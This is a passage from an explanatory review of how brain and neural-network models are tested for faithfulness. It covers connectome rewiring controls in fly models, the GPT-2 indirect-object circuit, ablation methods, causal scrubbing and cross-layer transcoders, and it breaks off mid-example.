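The control the reviewers wanted is common in other studies. Researchers rewire the connectome, train the original and rewired networks in the same way, and compare their performance. A purely random network is a weak control because it also changes how many connections each neuron has. Degree-preserving rewiring avoids this by swapping the targets of pairs of connections, so every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs.

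*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an advantage for the fly's real wiring over rewired and random networks. The controller, FlyGM, has one unit for each neuron in the fly's brain. Its connections are fixed, but training sets how sensory signals enter the network, how each unit responds and how the output becomes movement. The researchers measured, in degrees, how far the simulated fly's heading strayed from its target. The rewired and random networks gave every connection the same strength, so the fairest comparison is with a version of FlyGM that does the same.

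| Network | Error, slow straight walking | Error, sharp turns |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring, real connection strengths | 4.96 | 8.29 |
| Real wiring, equal strengths | 4.91 | 11.00 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring, equal strengths | 7.84 | 13.55 |
| Random wiring, equal strengths | 12.11 | 125.36 |
| Standard network without a connectome | 6.76 | 13.90 |

The pattern of connections accounts for the whole advantage over the degree-preserving network on straight walking and about half of it on sharp turns, where the rest comes from the strengths and signs of the connections.

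FlyGM's success at walking doesn't show that it has those signs right, because its trained parts may compensate for wrong ones. Jin and colleagues treat glutamate as excitatory, while Shiu and colleagues treat it as inhibitory. About a quarter of the neurons in the fly's brain probably use glutamate, so at least one of the two models has many wrong signs. In Shiu and colleagues' model, making glutamate excitatory stopped bitter tastes from inhibiting feeding.

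Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that the real wiring's apparent advantage over random wiring disappeared under fairer controls. Dhiman tested Lappalainen and colleagues' network on detecting which way an edge moves. In the first comparison, both the real and the random network started with parameters already trained on the real wiring. After five training steps, the real network's error was 0.514 and the random network's was 0.698. When both started from the same untrained parameters, the random network's error was lower by 0.002. The real network's other apparent advantage, lower activity, also disappeared under a degree-preserving control.

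This study is stronger evidence that the comparison was unfair than that wiring doesn't matter. Dhiman trained the networks for only 5 or 10 steps, while the original visual model had about 250,000. The errors were still around 0.5, which is what a network would score by always guessing zero if the error is averaged over the two coordinates of the direction, so the networks had probably learned almost nothing that their wiring could have helped with. The degree-preserving control was also mild, leaving at least two-thirds of the wiring unchanged. It made 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections, and each swap changes two connections.

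Inherited parameters are still a problem, as *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* shows with a mirror image of the visual system's wiring. With the same cell properties, the mirrored network performs a rotated version of the same calculation, so its wiring is not inherently worse. But its error was 32% higher when it used parameters and a decoder trained on the original wiring. That comparison therefore measured how well the parameters fitted the wiring they had been trained on.

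Rewiring can also improve a network's performance for reasons that have little to do with the question being tested. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) evolved simulated foragers with compressed versions of the fly's connectome. In the real wiring, only 0.012% of the output from the smell neurons goes directly to the neurons that command movement. Two standard methods of rewiring, including a degree-preserving one, raised this to more than 10%, giving the foragers a shortcut from smell to movement. Adding the shortcut to the real connectome improved its performance in all ten runs. Rewiring the same connections without creating a shortcut made almost no difference.

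Whether the real wiring outperforms randomized wiring can depend on the task, even within one circuit. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) reports tests of the circuit that tracks which way a fly is heading. When the task was holding a heading, the real wiring beat 29 of 30 random networks but only 24 of 30 degree-preserving ones, too few to establish an advantage. When the task was tracking turns, all 30 degree-preserving networks beat the real wiring.

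These comparisons test whether the wiring helps a network learn a task. If the real and rewired networks performed equally well, that wouldn't show that a modeler can ignore the wiring when explaining a fly, because the rewired network may do the task by another mechanism. The rewired network would also be useless for predicting what happens when an experimenter silences Phantom or Usnea, since its neurons no longer have the same partners. An advantage for the real wiring on a walking task doesn't show that the network's neurons have the same functions as the fly's.

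### Simulation, emulation and the necessary detail

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish simulation from emulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation matches a system's outputs but may not reproduce the internal processes that caused them. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same chain of internal causes as the original, down to the level of detail the modeler has chosen. In the terms used here, a simulation supports a prediction claim, and an emulation also requires a mechanism claim.

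Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it wasn't there. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, and a video of a walking fly has the same weakness as evidence about the fly's brain.

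The definition leaves open which level of detail to choose. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, rate models on separate scales for connectivity, cell types, plasticity, neuromodulation and other features. A model with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons is one step below the most detailed level for neurons, but a model without neuromodulators is at the bottom of the neuromodulation scale. They assess accuracy separately, by comparing a model's predictions with the animal, so a model can meet their minimum requirements for an emulation and still be inaccurate. They say it is a strictly empirical question which details are necessary, and they list glial cells, hormones, electrical junctions and neuropeptides among the features whose importance is still uncertain.

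Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, argue that no single level of detail is inherently right for modeling a brain. More detail generally improves a model but requires more data and computing power, so they recommend choosing the level by testing both neural activity and a wide range of skills. They also warn against dismissing details one by one because each has a small effect. For example, hundreds of genetic variants each have a small effect on human intelligence test scores, but their combined effect is large. Even if a model stays within tolerance when each of a hundred details is removed separately, it also needs to be tested with all hundred removed.

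Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with small animals, where researchers can collect wiring, molecular data and recordings from the same individual and find out which details a faithful model needs. They want to test the model's responses to controlled disturbances as well as its behavior in a simulated body. Shiu and colleagues' work on the Usnea cell type shows on a small scale how this could work. When their model made a wrong prediction about these cells, they suspected it had left out a mechanism, and an experiment on that mechanism in living flies supported this.

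## A language model circuit and the parts it leaves out

Researchers can set any internal value in an artificial neural network exactly, leave everything else alone and run the same input again, which nobody can do in a fly. This lets them directly test a claim that the parts they left out don't matter, by altering those parts and checking whether the behavior changes. The best-known test of this kind concerns a small language model and one type of sentence.

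A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. For every token, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream. Each head and MLP takes this sum as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model turns the sum at the final token into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

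A circuit is a subset of these parts that researchers believe produces a particular behavior. It is a model of the network that omits all the other parts.

### Twenty-six heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for the circuit that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured performance by subtracting John's logit from Mary's. Over many sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John. The model gave the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

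This measure ignores every word except the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model is only 79.7% accurate on the task, probably because another word, such as "the", sometimes scores higher than both names.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, looking for heads whose replacement changed the logit difference. They describe three main steps:

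1. Duplicate token heads detect that John has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads pay less attention to John (S stands for subject).
3. Name mover heads copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output.

The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, including some supporting heads. Ablating all the other heads lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the original performance.

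This test is better evidence for an omission claim than matching outputs, because the researchers changed the parts they had declared irrelevant. It is also stricter in one respect than conditional irrelevance, which holds the model's variables fixed while the omitted details vary. Here, the circuit's heads had to recompute their outputs without relying on the other heads.

But the result covers only the omitted heads, because the researchers left all the MLPs running. The 26 heads can't do the task by themselves. When the researchers ablated every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, which means the model preferred the wrong name.

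The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism by replacing the S-inhibition heads' outputs with those from a sentence in which the two names had swapped roles. The difference changed from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now preferred John almost as strongly as it had preferred Mary. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, as the circuit implies, repeating Mary as well should cause mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong preferences from 0.7% to 23.4%, while with a similar sentence about John the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit, but the prediction still held for sentences unlike those they used to find the circuit.

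### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

To ablate a head, researchers have to choose what to put in place of its output. Each common choice tests a different claim.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it means for the part to be irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | The behavior survives if the part contributes nothing |
| Mean | The part's average output over a set of reference inputs | The behavior survives if the part always gives its average output |
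| Resampling | The part's output on another input, chosen at random | The behavior doesn't need any information the part carries about the current input |

Suppose a head outputs 4 on half of all sentences and 6 on the rest. If a later part of the network only checks whether this number is above 3, zero ablation changes the result, while mean and resampling ablation don't. If the later part instead calculates the squared distance from 5, the result is always 1 in the undisturbed network. Mean ablation changes it to 0, but resampling leaves it at 1. In both cases, it makes no difference whether the head outputs 4 or 6, and only resampling shows this both times.

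Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because zero ablation sets activations to an arbitrary value and gave noisy results. They took their averages from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. Averages from ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which is a clue to the answer. What counts as "irrelevant" therefore also depends on the reference inputs.

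Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for resampling because researchers usually want to know whether a part carries task-relevant information, and deleting the part does not test this. Resampling also comes closer to testing conditional irrelevance, since it tries many values of the omitted part rather than the single value used in mean ablation.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, think the right choice of ablation depends on the question. They examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, which shows that the connection is necessary, but resampling replaces it with identical information, so the connection looks irrelevant. Like k in the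 y = kx example, a constant can be essential without showing up in a test that never changes it. For IOI, zero ablation would include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation treats that behavior as given.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit doesn't test what the parts inside it do. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test both together. Suppose a network reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is above 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second and part D combines their answers, while part C and the third number don't matter. Causal scrubbing tests this as follows:

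1. Write the hypothesis as a diagram that shows what each important part computes and which other parts it depends on.
2. Choose an input, such as 5, 6, 7, and work backward from the output.
3. For each important part, randomly choose an input on which the hypothesis gives that part the same value. Part A can use its activation from the input 8, 0, 4, because 8 is also above 3.
4. For each part that supposedly doesn't matter, use its activation from any random input.
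5. Continue back to the inputs, then compare the network's performance with its original performance over many such runs.

If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay the same, even though the final output combines pieces from many different inputs. Step 3 tests the claim about mechanism, and step 4 tests the claim about what the circuit leaves out.

Redwood Research first tried the method on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers thought that two heads checked whether the string started with an open parenthesis and had equal numbers of each kind, and that a third head checked that no parenthesis closed before it opened. They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with randomly shuffled answers. A detailed account of the first two heads scored 88%, a detailed account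 of the third scored 84%, and both together scored 72%. The combined score was lower because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements. Testing the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run.

The second test concerned induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after the sequence A, B, …, A. The standard account of how they work recovered only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. The researchers then revised the account to let the heads compare three consecutive tokens and receive information by more routes, which raised the score to 86%. Because they used the score to guide these revisions, the 86% partly reflects how closely they fitted the account to the test.

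A false hypothesis can still pass causal scrubbing. If two features always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a part detects. Some parts suppress a rule that the network would otherwise apply too often. On inputs where the rule works, disrupting those parts improves performance, which can hide the harm from leaving out other parts.

Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later wrote that its main contribution was "negative results about interpretability" and that it had given mediocre results on the IOI circuit. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has fully explained a behavior in a realistic model, and would judge methods by how useful they are in practical tasks. Another researcher replied that explanations of some very small models had held up well.

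### Backup heads

Even careful ablation can make an important part look unimportant. The three name mover heads supply most of the answer in the intact model, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. The researchers added eight of these other heads to the circuit and called them backup name mover heads. They suspect that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network so that it learns to work without them.

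The problem from the earlier y = max(a, b) example also occurs in this trained network. Ablating only the name movers, or only the backups, makes the ablated group look unnecessary.

Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a further test, called completeness. It removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compares their performance. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, the two should perform about equally well whichever heads are removed. The circuit did well when the researchers removed random heads or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference of 3.56.

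"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit of 13 attention heads, with no backup heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was off by 0.46. But it was much easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Ranking the circuits by how well they matched the undisturbed model would have favored the one that left out more of the mechanism.

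### How the score depends on the method

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit with small changes to the procedure. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions the circuit specified. Averaging over more reference sentences raised the score.

The largest concern came from ablating connections instead of whole heads. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads, which cuts off a head's output to all later parts of the model. When Miller and colleagues ablated only the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions it specified, the median score was well over 100%. This is also an error, because it means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

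The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so averaging the differences first gives a score of 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the full model on either sentence. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%.

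The real circuit's scores on individual sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores can get this extreme when the full model gives the two names nearly equal probabilities, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. Miller and colleagues also compared the methods in seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices, so readers can't directly compare their scores.

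### Ordinary sentences that break the circuit

A circuit's worst results may reveal more about what it omits than its average result does. To find them, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, paired each of 1,000 IOI sentences with each of 1,000 sentences for resampling, making a million pairs. For each pair, they compared the circuit's probabilities for every possible next token with the full model's.

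Some of the circuit's worst failures were on ordinary sentences. After "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the full model's top prediction was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". The researchers suggest that heads outside the circuit become important when a sentence mentions a romantic object. Six of the ten worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, but four of those six used the same sentence about a kiss, and the other four cases involved a basketball. These cases therefore show the pattern less clearly than they first seem to, although the researchers report further evidence for it.

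Their test was harder than the original because the resampled sentence could mention a different place and object, although neither should matter under the proposed mechanism. When the researchers kept the place and object the same, the circuit did better on average but still failed badly on some sentences. A circuit for another task, completing a phrase such as "from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, was more reliable. Even in its ten worst cases, its top prediction matched the full model's.

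### Many circuits in one small network

More than one circuit could pass on every input. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check this exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is.

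The researchers tried to explain the network in two ways. They first deleted every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons with logical steps that fitted their activity, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Their other approach started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each possible match between an algorithm and the network with interchange interventions, which copy an internal value from one input's run into another's. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

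The 85 circuits show why a successful ablation test doesn't prove that the omitted parts do nothing. Each circuit is sufficient on its own, but some of the parts it omits belong to other sufficient circuits. A researcher who found only one of the circuits could easily mistake it for the network's mechanism.

As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but the reduction leveled off after four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

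XOR has only four input combinations, so it is an easy test for a circuit to pass. A language model handles far more inputs and tasks, which may rule out many alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. They add that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control the network. For a claim about mechanism, choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because in their experiments that criterion still left more than one explanation.

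Different language models can also perform the same task in different ways. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite earlier findings that GPT-2 small and medium share an IOI circuit, while models in the Pythia family use another. Their method is meant to detect such differences without first describing either algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering the parts outside its circuit, then compare the variants' internal activity. Average similarity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them. The method assumes that altering the parts outside a circuit leaves the algorithm unchanged, so it depends on the omission claim being true.

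### Formal tests and shared benchmarks

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turns the usual claims about circuits into three statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a given input. The independence test checks whether the parts left after removing the circuit carry no information about the full model's performance. The minimality test identifies connections that matter no more than ones the researchers added at random.

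Two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand passed all three tests. Of the four circuits found in trained models, an induction circuit passed two, a circuit for completing Python documentation passed one, and the IOI and year circuits passed none. The tests are strict. The year circuit failed even though it had done well in the search for bad cases, and a circuit that performed very slightly worse than the full model on every input would fail the equivalence test completely. However, a flawed circuit may pass if the data set is too small to reveal the flaw, because each test assumes that the circuit is ideal until the data show otherwise. Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones and concluded that the discovered circuits were far from random, even where they fell short of the ideal.

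Shared benchmarks now make it easier to compare methods for finding circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced one with four tasks and five models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on it, which combined scores for circuits of several sizes so that entrants couldn't do well by choosing one favorable size. Combining several methods helped, as did filtering out parts whose contributions were unstable. The scores show which methods find parts that preserve the behavior under the benchmark's ablations, but other circuits might preserve it too.

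Published circuits are also becoming less useful as test cases. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a GPT-5 answer that describes the types of head in the IOI circuit and their roles, though it credits the work to the wrong organization. An AI agent that names the right heads may therefore be repeating the literature instead of analyzing the network.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, proposed a common framework for evaluating explanations of neural networks. It asks five questions:

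- Do the importance scores given to parts agree with the effects of intervening on them?
- How much of the behavior does the explanation cover?
- Does it stay the same when researchers change the random seed, the settings or the wording of the inputs?
- Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behavior?
- Does the explanation help people predict what the model will do or fix its errors?

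They recommend comparing a circuit with equally large random sets of parts and reporting the cases the circuit fails to explain. They write that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behavior and that the remaining parts may handle unusual cases.

The framework's scores still need careful interpretation. Necessity, for example, is the share of performance lost when researchers ablate a part, and the three name mover heads score only 5% because the backups take over. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that other metrics may suit some purposes better and that their own success thresholds may be arbitrary. Researchers therefore have to decide how much they can leave unexplained and still make their claim.

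## Replacement models that imitate a network part by part

The IOI circuit explains what 26 attention heads do, but it leaves the MLPs running without explaining them. MLPs are harder to interpret because each contains thousands of units called neurons, many of which respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

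Researchers therefore often swap the MLPs for larger parts in which only a few units are active at a time, and train these parts to imitate the originals. They study the resulting network, called a replacement model, in place of the original, hoping that it has mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that it produces its outputs by the same internal steps.

### Transcoders

A transcoder imitates one MLP by predicting its output from its input, using a large set of units called features. Because few features are active at once, researchers can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For example, one feature might respond to mentions of Texas. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters were at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders, an earlier tool.

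A sparse autoencoder reproduces its input activations, so it describes what a network represents at one point, whereas a transcoder describes a calculation. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that researchers underestimated this difference. An autoencoder that reproduces activations accurately using understandable features gives a valid account of what the activations contain. But a transcoder can predict an MLP's output accurately while calculating it differently from the MLP, and it may then fail on unfamiliar inputs.

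Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates all of a model's MLPs together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are:

- a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)
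- ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the weights and thresholds to minimize:

Loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · w_ℓi · a_ℓi)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the predicted output and the MLP's true output y_ℓ. The second is a sparsity penalty, where a_ℓi is the activation of feature i at layer ℓ, w_ℓi is the overall size of that feature's output weights, and c and λ are constants. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active features.

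Neither term refers to the steps inside the MLP. The penalty can even favor a different mechanism that gives the same outputs with fewer active features.

### An exact match by construction

Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on an 18-layer language model. When they replaced all the MLPs with it, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of the prompts. Errors compound in such a model because each layer receives the imperfect output of the layers before it.

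The test was harder than average because it included only prompts on which the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence. The choice of prompts can change such scores a lot. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but with a separate transcoder for each layer and only on prompts from the tasks being studied.

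To explain the original's output on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues needed a closer match, so they built a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record its attention patterns, which determine how much each head reads from each earlier token, and the factors it uses to rescale its activations.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their recorded values.
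3. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction.

The local replacement model matches all the original's activations and outputs on that prompt exactly, but it would do so with any transcoder, however bad. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, the error term is 3. If the transcoder predicts 0, the error term is 10, and the total is 10 in both cases. The match is therefore no evidence that the transcoder is right, just as O'Hagan's correction term could make any slope fit the machine's data.

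The error terms are constants, so the match can fail when an intervention changes the activations. Suppose an intervention on an earlier layer raises the MLP's output from 10 to 12 but the transcoder's prediction only from 7 to 8. The local replacement model still adds the original error of 3, so it gives 11 instead of 12.

Ameisen and colleagues use the local replacement model to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs, and its connections show how strongly each node directly affects another. The error nodes contain whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They affect other nodes, but the graph doesn't show what causes them, and researchers can't interpret them.

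Sometimes the error nodes contain most of the explanation. In one example, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that comes from nodes other than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. It is usually lower, because a path counts only if it contains no error nodes. If a tenth of the input at each step comes from error nodes, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the influence remains after five steps.

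*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The best transcoder averaged 0.902 for completeness but only 0.617 for replacement, so error nodes still accounted for more than a third of the influence on the output. The paper also found that a transcoder with a larger reconstruction error can have a higher replacement score. One with 452 active features per token scored 0.589, while a more accurate one with 360 scored 0.577, probably because more active features provide more paths through the graph. Neither completeness nor replacement measures whether the features work the same way as the original MLPs.

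Freezing the attention patterns hides another part of the mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed the model copying the letter B from the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified that option as correct, because that step depended on the attention patterns, which the graph treats as given.

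### Testing the graphs on the original model

Because the local replacement model may work differently from the original, researchers treat its graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". The graph suggested that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. It also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

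The researchers labeled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, while the features for naming a capital barely changed. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model output "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, because swapping the state features should not produce California's capital if the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

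Some of the other effects were almost certain to agree with the graph. Suppose the graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. With the attention patterns frozen, the connection from A to B is a fixed set of weights, so suppressing A is nearly bound to reduce B. A useful test has to measure the effects on C and the final word, where mechanisms missing from the graph could change the result. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

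The interventions were also coarse. Researchers usually changed several features at once and often chose the layer where the effect was largest. To change the answer, they often had to push features well below zero instead of switching them off. Success under these conditions shows that the features can affect the output in the predicted direction, but it is weaker evidence about how much the features contribute when nobody intervenes.

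In more systematic tests, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the graphs' predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the predicted and actual effects were in the same order. They then made the same changes to the activations of the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. But the differences grew over later layers, and the sizes of the effects could become very inaccurate. The local replacement model matches the original exactly on the prompt when no activations are changed, but much less well after an intervention.

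Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are the successes, so they show what the method can reveal but not how reliable it is on a new prompt.

### How a transcoder learns the wrong absolute value

In a large language model, nobody knows the true mechanism well enough to say exactly where a transcoder departs from it. Olah therefore built a tiny network with a known mechanism. It takes a list of numbers x and outputs the absolute value of each:

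y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One neuron handles positive values of x_i and another handles negative values. Each number in the list affects only its own output.

In the basic training data, each number is either 0 or drawn at random from between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns almost exactly the right mechanism. Olah then repeated one data point, p, which has 1 in its first three positions and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognizes p and outputs it whole:

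p · ReLU(λ(x_1 + x_2 + x_3) − b)

Here λ and b are learned numbers (this λ is unrelated to the one in the training loss). The network treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorized something that the network did not. The sparsity penalty causes this because the true mechanism needs three active features to handle p, one for each 1, while the memorizing feature handles it alone. The transcoder also adjusts its ordinary features for those three positions so that they stay off when the input is p.

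The network and the transcoder give different outputs when x_1 changes slightly. Suppose that λ = 1 and b = 2, so the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1 when the input is p. Reducing x_1 from 1 to 0.9 lowers the network's first output to 0.9 and leaves the second and third at 1. In the transcoder, the same change lowers the feature's activation to 0.9, so all three outputs fall to 0.9 if no other feature becomes active.

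Olah found that this kind of memorization requires both a repeated point in the training data and a training penalty on active features. The amount of memorization depended on the product of the two, so a strong penalty can make even modest repetition a problem. Internet text contains many repeated passages, such as software licenses, so these conditions are likely to occur in practice.

One remedy is to train the transcoder to respond to small changes in the same way as the network. The Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, the first three rows and columns of the network's Jacobian are:

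| | x_1 | x_2 | x_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y_2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y_3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the example with λ = 1, every entry in the transcoder's table is 1. Olah added a term to the training loss that penalizes the squared difference between the two tables. Calculating the whole table for a large model would take a lot of computation, so the method compares how the network and the transcoder respond to changes in random directions, which gives the same result on average.

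Adding the new term removed the memorizing feature, although the ordinary features for the three positions remained slightly distorted. Olah calls the work preliminary and notes two problems. A transcoder could satisfy the term with features that are barely active but have very large weights. Matching a real model's Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable, because neurons that represent several concepts at once add small, irrelevant entries to it.

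Olah also gives a reason to think that a replacement model's mechanisms can't differ too much from the network's. A transcoder has to predict the network's true state after every layer, with only one nonlinear step to do it. Different sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list, but two that also had the same contents in memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. This argument limits how far the mechanisms can diverge across layers, but it doesn't rule out differences within one layer, which is where the absolute-value transcoder went wrong.

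### When two steps become one

Cross-layer transcoders weaken this safeguard because a feature that reads from an early layer can write directly to a much later one. Ameisen and colleagues noticed a possible example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". When each layer had its own transcoder, the graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder merged the Copenhagen features into the first layer, and the reinforcement disappeared from the graph. This graph is easier to read, but if the original model does use the reinforcement, the graph omits part of the model's mechanism.

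*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tests this with a network whose mechanism is known. The network receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. It has to decide whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The researchers set its weights by hand so that it does this in two steps:

- The first layer calculates e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1). Either e or f is 1 if a and b differ, and either g or h is 1 if c and d differ.
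- The second layer calculates i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

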